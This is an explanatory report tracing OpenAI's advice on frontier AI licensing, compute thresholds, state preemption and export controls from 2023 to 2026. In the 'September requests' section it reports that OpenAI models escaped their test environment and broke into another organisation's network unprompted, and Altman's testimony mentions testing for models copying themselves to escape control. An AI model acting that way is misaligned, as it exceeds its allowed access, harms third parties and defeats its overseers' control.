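# OpenAI's positions on compute thresholds, licensing and export controls, 2023–2026

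## How compute thresholds, licences, preemption and export controls work

OpenAI has changed its advice to the US government on regulating the most powerful AI systems. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and in June 2026 it proposed mandatory testing by a federal agency with no power to stop a release.

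A compute threshold limits a rule to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A licence is government permission to train or release a model. Preemption is federal law overriding state law. Export controls limit which foreign countries and buyers may receive American chips, models or other technology. The debate over all four mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

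### Licence, registration and pre-release evaluation

A company needs a licence before it acts, and the government can later withdraw that licence. The company applies, shows that it meets the conditions, and waits for an agency to decide. If the agency refuses or never answers, the company cannot release the model.

Registration only requires a developer to notify an agency that it is training a covered model and to provide the information the law requires. The agency may be able to punish a failure to report, but the developer does not need its approval to proceed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed this kind of duty, requiring developers above a compute threshold to report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department.

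Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before the public can use it. How much it restricts developers depends on what happens after a bad result. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would recommend fixes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty, whereas under a licensing system it would have to wait for approval.

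Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, published a different design the same month. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) lists grounds on which an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models, such as an independent evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, or an evaluator who had too little time or access to do the work properly. To guard against overreach, the agency might have to seek the ban in court instead of imposing it. This falls short of a licence because developers need no permission in advance, but the government could still block further releases. Khan's (2026) critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which borrows its title from OpenAI's paper, likens Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime.

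Testing can also be voluntary. An executive order described in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls on developers to submit advanced models for review. The White House put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating the risks, but OpenAI wanted a civilian body, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A Senate bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* would require developers to give the NSA access to covered frontier models.

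### Preemption

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override, or preempt, a state's AI law by passing its own. Congress decides how much state law to preempt, and courts interpret the law's scope where the wording is unclear. A company then follows one set of national rules on the matters Congress has preempted and state law on everything else.

The effect of preemption on the company depends on how broadly federal law overrides state law and which federal duties replace the state ones. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. OpenAI's proposal would preempt state laws that regulate "the same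 frontier safety risks" as the new federal framework. Khan warns that unless Congress defines that phrase precisely, litigants will fight over it for years. Anthropic would allow preemption only for named functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and only once a federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in its own proposal.

### Export controls

Export controls depend on the item, its destination and the buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most of the rules that matter for AI and decides individual cases. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted country must apply for an export licence. An export licence permits a sale abroad, whereas the licence Altman called for in 2023 would permit a company to build or release a model.

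The same export controls can also cover model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the government rescinded that May, sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and weights. Export controls can affect domestic releases too. Lau and colleagues report that new controls in June 2026 forced Anthropic to remove public access to one of its models. OpenAI's evaluator could not require such a removal.

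### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that computers perform while training a model. It does not measure how fast the computers work.

For a language model, two quantities give a good estimate: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

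training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations. That is just under 10^26, the threshold in most American proposals, and training on another 2 trillion tokens would put the model over it.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the compute total. If the trillion-parameter model used an eighth of its parameters at a time, its total would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Later rounds of training add more compute, and a law has to specify whether to count it.

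### Thresholds in law

| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
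| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the high thresholds in US bills to the Biden order. None of these laws is a licensing scheme. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It was vetoed after a fight in which OpenAI took part.

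Crossing the European threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. California instead uses the compute count alone to decide whether a model is a frontier model.

The alternative to a compute threshold is a capability threshold, a legal trigger based on what a model can do in tests. OpenAI uses both kinds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU rules, covers the models those laws define. A typical capability threshold in that document is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

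### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They attributed any further gains in newer models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

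At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The second figure is well below the European threshold of 10^25. The tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equals about 15 months of progress.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues distrust the results from the family with the highest estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold. Even at threefold a year, 10^26 falls to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a legislature that used the lower estimate would face the same problem a little later.

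In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on the company's training compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. The total includes later rounds of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but many of its strong models are not subject to the reports that the law requires for each new frontier model.

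Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals.

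A second weakness would remain even if the number kept pace. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments built their rules on the assumption that larger initial training runs produce more advanced models, while companies were turning to models that use more computation to reason when they answer. None of the thresholds in the table counts that computation. SB 53 does count reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results, so that stage is a lesser problem for it.

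### The case for compute thresholds

A developer knows its compute figure before training starts, because it has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training run itself. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and their results need interpretation, which makes them much more open to dispute than a count of operations. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule that out.

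Outsiders can rarely check a developer's compute figure, though, because laboratories keep their totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that outside estimates for Claude had generally been too high. A compute threshold works only if the developer reports honestly or the government can inspect its records.

The other advantage of a high threshold is that it exempts small developers. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a well-run job, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, so few university groups or young companies will cross the threshold by accident.

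Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve weakens this protection. By the same calculation, training with 10^25 operations costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November 2026 that a 10^25 cutoff could burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that many strong models are far below 10^27.

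The objection is sound against a rule that uses only a 10^25 compute threshold, but much weaker against Anthropic's version, which covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint gives no number. It would target only "the most capable systems" and leave policymakers to set the threshold, so nobody can yet say which start-ups would have to pay for its audits and tests.

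## Licensing and thresholds: from a revocable licence to a government test that cannot block release

### The 2023 licence

Sam Altman proposed licensing to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His written proposal was more cautious than his spoken one. In the prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) advised the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration gives a government no power to refuse, so this wording left open whether anyone could stop a release. Altman's aim was to make companies test their models before release, using both internal and outside testers, and publish the results. He also wanted a range of experts and organisations to keep the safety standards up to date, and asked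 policymakers to consider how licensing could work across borders.

Under questioning, Altman dropped registration as an alternative to licensing. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards and test for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit compliance. Altman said compute would be the easiest threshold to use, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to list capabilities that would bring a model under the licence. He thought this would be harder to do but more accurate, and would leave researchers, start-ups and open-source developers alone.

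OpenAI repeated the idea in other texts that spring. In the essay "Governance of superintelligence", Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the largest AI projects and restrict deployment. Its oversight would apply above a threshold set by either capability or resources such as compute. In June OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, that it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. In July "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper that several OpenAI employees co-wrote with academics and staff from other laboratories, called for safety standards and mandatory reporting, and discussed licensing as one way to enforce the standards.

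The essay and the June comment were both about systems more powerful than those on the market. GPT-4, OpenAI's best product at the time, would probably not have needed a licence.

### Objections in 2023

The most common complaint was that licences protect the companies that already have them. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, compared requiring a licence to train models to requiring one to write code, and said it would concentrate power further. Altman's answer was that the threshold would exempt small developers. That would protect a university group or a company building on somebody else's model, but a rival trying to overtake OpenAI would have to cross the threshold and wait for an agency's permission.

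In June 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Documents from the European Commission showed that in September 2022 the company had argued against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a label that would have brought much stricter requirements. Later drafts of the Act did not apply the label. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's goal.

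The lobbying did not contradict Altman's testimony, because it took place eight months before the Senate hearing and concerned a model far below any threshold he had in mind. But it suggests that OpenAI found strict rules easier to accept for future systems than for the products it was selling.

### Against prior approval, 2025

OpenAI's next major submission to Washington, sent by its chief global affairs officer in March 2025, contained the company's proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The proposals relied on a voluntary partnership with the federal government and did not include a licence.

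On 8 May Altman returned to the Senate, before the Commerce Committee. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported that he warned about losing ground to China. When Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be disastrous.

Cruz asked about approval for AI in general, whereas Altman's 2023 proposal would have required licences only for the strongest models. Opposing the first was consistent with supporting the second, though many observers took Altman's answer as a reversal. By June 2026 he opposed both general approval and licences for the strongest models.

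### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI released its federal blueprint on 3 June with a short announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Under the blueprint's testing scheme, CAISI evaluates a model before release and recommends fixes, and the developer decides what to do.

The evaluation would become mandatory for the most capable models only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity." The blueprint first asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. OpenAI gives no date and does not say who would decide that CAISI is ready.

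CAISI would then examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. Developers update their models constantly, so the law would also have to define how large a change requires a new evaluation. Companies could share a model with outside testers before or during the government's review.

Other duties would apply whether or not a release was coming:

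- Large frontier developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the safety rules, including their own published safety framework.
- Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified. These would look at matters a release test can miss, such as powerful models that a company uses only internally. They would also track recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI speeding up the development of AI.
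- Companies would report critical safety incidents and face penalties for breaking the rules. On liability, OpenAI asks only that the law preserve accountability for severe harms and give no "blanket safe harbors".

Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that lacked a recognised safety evaluation. This would put commercial pressure on developers to have their models evaluated, but not to get good results, because a model that did badly would still have been evaluated.

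### How critics read it

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, read the blueprint clause by clause and found that "mandatory" meant something closer to "advisory". A developer that rejected CAISI's advice would risk only bad publicity and later lawsuits. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, since a court judgment cannot undo the release of a biological weapon.

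Khan's criticism of the deadline is even stronger. An overloaded CAISI would miss more deadlines, so the rule would restrict developers least when the government was least able to check them. The House draft of June 2026 implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan doubts that this would be enough to compete with industry for staff. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. That seems a reasonable fix that would burden developers little and still protect them from indefinite delay.

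Khan also questions the audits, because few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer and the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. She argues that, with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government staff could do the audits themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently. She does see one real advantage in OpenAI's design, that no single official could act as a censor between a company and the public.

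The blogger thezvi was more favourable, writing in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan could be a "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good. Most of those details are still missing. Khan points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rule all depend on the term.

### Lobbying against approval

Altman spent the week of the blueprint's release in Washington. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, reported that he would oppose proposals to require government approval of new models before release. He would also ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing and more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Rozen noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's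 profits if they slowed releases.

President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing. OpenAI asked for compulsory tests in its blueprint, though Altman opposed letting the tester block a model's release. The blueprint contradicts Stanciuc (2026), who in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* interpreted Altman's visit as an effort to keep the tests voluntary.

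Anthropic took the opposite position a week later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for government power to stop dangerous releases and for fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic would let policymakers begin with lighter powers and strengthen them as models and evaluators improved. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. OpenAI had faced the same accusation in 2023 when it called for licensing.

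### Approval without a law

Within weeks, two White House offices nonetheless asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

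OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after what it called a green light from US government leadership, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them.

For those two weeks OpenAI worked under something close to a licence, without the published standards or right of appeal that a statute could provide. On 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach" with set timelines. It wanted the federal government to lead the testing, with a stronger CAISI, because states lack access to classified information. Lehane also wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm instead of relying mostly on accountability afterwards. This is in tension with the blueprint, which leaves only accountability afterwards if a developer rejects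 CAISI's advice.

### The September requests

That same month, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. A group of senators cited the incident in an August letter, warning that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

On 9 September OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gave three reasons. Astra, OpenAI's new model, was more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI's research showed that AI agents could complete some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the prospect of recursive self-improvement called for "extreme caution". Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned,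 even if the bill was not the one OpenAI would have written.

Most of the requests, including common testing rules, independent assessment and incident reporting, came from the June blueprint. Lehane added that the law should make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, defined as violating human intent or set boundaries. If a model broke through another organisation's security during development and gained access to its protected systems, he said, the developer should have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. This rule would have required OpenAI to give such notice after its own July incident.

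Press reports added one request that OpenAI did not make. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's demands on Congress. In Lehane's text, the gate is an internal practice that OpenAI could drop whenever it chose. The company required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its own staff could use it.

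Lehane also wanted governments to agree on when development should "slow or stop", which goes further than the blueprint's testing scheme. He did not say who would enforce such an agreement, and he neither repeated nor withdrew the June objection to a power to block releases. On 15 September, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

The complaint that regulation favours incumbents also returned. The Next Web observed that OpenAI already did everything on its own list, so the law would cost it little, while a smaller company would "have to build a department" to comply. Lehane replied that the rules should cover only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories. Khan had already identified the weakness in this argument when she compared the June audits and tests to a tollbooth for a start-up about to join that group. How much this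 burden matters depends on where Congress sets the threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act

OpenAI partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act that month. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

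| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, undergo a yearly audit |
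| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Give an independent verification organisation continuous access to assess its safeguards |

A start-up that can spend $1 billion can probably afford an auditor, so much of the tollbooth objection does not apply at these figures. Developers would register, and only the verifiers would need a licence.

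The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The power is narrower than the 2023 licence, since a company could release a model without first getting permission, but it goes well beyond what OpenAI proposed for CAISI.

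OpenAI supports "parts" of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lehane endorsed the independent audits at a roundtable with lawmakers on 15 September. CBS News called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The company had already asked for annual audits in June, so the new step was backing them in a bill.

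The endorsement came late. Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* as most supportive of separate bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November midterms was essentially gone. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), ends with its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

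OpenAI planned to try again after the vote. VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 1 November that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August for the last weeks of the old Congress. Lehane now called for "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards that would keep people in control of the most powerful systems. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Frontier's *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability* (2026), so any bill that fails this year will face a Congress that is likely to be harder on AI companies. Mandatory safeguards would also need an enforcer, which again raises the question of a government power to stop a developer.

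### Capability in principle, compute in law

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred thresholds based on capability, and OpenAI asked for "capability-based" rules in 2026. Despite this preference, most of the laws OpenAI supports use compute thresholds, as does the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework adopts the definitions in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, both of which start from a compute threshold.

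A law can combine the two kinds of trigger, using a compute count to determine which companies have to test their models and the test results to determine what safeguards they need. SB 53 works roughly this way, because it requires developers above its compute threshold to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Altman's 2023 answer was compatible with such a compromise.

The choice matters most for a strong model trained with little compute, which a capability trigger would cover and a 10^26 rule would miss. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them as algorithms improve. On this point, OpenAI's preference is better policy than the bill it partly endorsed.

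A law triggered only by capability must still say who has to run the tests, and those tests are unfinished. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, two of the main risks OpenAI wants the rules to address, and that even the methods for cyber and biological risks are unsettled. Until that changes, a capability-based law will still need a compute or spending figure to decide whose models the government examines.

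## State laws and federal preemption: from opposing SB 1047 to backing state bills

### What SB 1047 required

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to secure a large model against theft before training began, to have a way to shut the model down completely, and to have a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check.

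SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

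SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue developers that broke its rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the bill's thresholds. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

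### OpenAI's letter of August 2024

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August, a week before the final votes. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them.

Kwon argued mainly on national security grounds that the federal government was best placed to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies had the expertise. He warned that states would spread that expertise too thinly if they competed with these bodies for scarce specialists.

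That is a good argument against a state testing laboratory, which SB 1047 would not have created. Developers would have tested their own models, private auditors would have checked compliance, and the bill would have required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The federal alternative was also weak. Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order, companies' voluntary commitments, and bills in Congress that would support the institute, AI research and education. President Trump revoked the order five months later.

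Kwon also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and argued that a single federal framework would help the United States lead on global standards. A patchwork is most burdensome when states impose conflicting duties. In August 2024 no state had a frontier safety law for SB 1047 to conflict with, so Kwon's warning was a prediction about future state laws.

His argument about talent was the weakest. He wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. He did not estimate how many would leave. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company was based, so a company that moved to Texas but kept selling its models in California would not obviously have escaped the law.

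Kwon never discussed the bill's compute threshold, although Altman had told the Senate a year earlier that he preferred thresholds based on capability. Kwon was content for states to legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and for them to help build data centres and power plants.

### Wiener's reply and the veto

Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was overstating, because Kwon had objected to enforcement by the state attorney general and to the new board. But both objections concerned who would enforce the rules, and Kwon did not say that the shutdown capability, the safety protocol or the audits were unworkable.

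Lawmakers had already narrowed the attorney general's role a week before the letter. Silicon Republic reported that, at Anthropic's suggestion, they removed the power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. The final text still let the attorney general act against an imminent threat.

Wiener had a better answer to the argument for federal rules. He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and said California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. More than two years later, Congress had not passed a frontier safety law.

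Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September for a reason Kwon had not raised. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He disagreed that California had no role in addressing national security risks, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

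Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI wanted, but disagreed with the company's main argument. His own objection to the bill's compute threshold is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The best defence of his position is that SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not ban any release, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage.

### Voluntary testing in exchange for preemption

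In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, OpenAI proposed in its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, that companies developing large language models could volunteer to work with federal national security agencies. Together they would design evaluations, test models and share information, with help from experts who had access to classified intelligence. In return, the companies would be exempt from state rules on the types of risk that those agencies handled.

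For example, if a state required safeguards against biological weapons, a participating company could ignore that requirement but would still have to obey the state's deepfake law. A company that stayed out of the federal scheme would have to obey both. OpenAI did not make the exemption depend on a model's test results, so a participant could avoid a binding state law without having to follow a binding federal law in its place.

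Lehane (2025) took the idea further in OpenAI's March submission to the White House. He counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year and offered cooperation with the government in exchange for relief from them. Later in the document, he made a narrower request for liability protections for participating companies, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. He cited SB 1047 as an example, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier.

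The 781 bills covered every kind of AI regulation, including some subjects on which OpenAI had told Wiener that states should legislate. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many frontier safety laws a developer might face.

Lehane also argued that state laws would help China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. In a footnote, he acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress, though the White House could support it.

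In *Star-Spangled AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the January document a pivot towards the incoming administration. ARI said OpenAI had written it in conservative-friendly language, though the company had been stressing the need for government oversight two years earlier. It liked several of the proposals, including closer work with national security agencies, but complained that OpenAI conceded very little while asking for total preemption of state safety rules.

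"Total" goes too far, since the exemption covered only risks that federal agencies would handle. The complaint about how little OpenAI conceded is fair.

Lehane gave his reasons in an Axios interview, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He said states were treating AI like social media, whereas OpenAI saw it as closer to electricity, a technology that underlies everything else. He thought companies had become comfortable with releasing their products responsibly, and that the biggest risk might now be missing the opportunity. He also said OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going", which does little to rebut the charge that the company changed its position for political reasons.

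Still, OpenAI had wanted federal rules instead of state ones when Biden was president. Its request to the federal government changed more, from the regulation Kwon called for in 2024 to the voluntary partnership Lehane later asked for.

### SB 53

Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to block state AI laws with a moratorium in a budget bill. OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a frontier safety law. The payments news site PYMNTS interpreted the letter as a change of strategy, with OpenAI now looking to the states for uniform rules.

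In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The letter does not mention SB 53. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have complied with California's rules without doing anything new.

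This resembled the January trade, except that California rather than Congress would grant the exemption. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures. It asked California to exempt small developers, which often could not afford to comply.

Accounts differ on how hard OpenAI fought SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. The August letter fits either account because Lehane sought an easier way to comply but did not ask Newsom to reject the bill.

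Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the law, "if implemented correctly", as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. Developers must report most serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, so OpenAI was now supporting a law with a kind of enforcement it had opposed in 2024.

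### New York, Illinois and reverse federalism

OpenAI later supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which have stronger requirements than SB 53. In Illinois, it first backed a different bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, the company dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

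OpenAI calls its approach reverse federalism. Lehane said in July 2026 that states should pass laws that mirror one another, creating a national standard in practice that Congress could later write into federal law. He credited California with establishing the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent checks.

Lehane named three elements that he wanted every state to adopt:

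- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments and published results
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits

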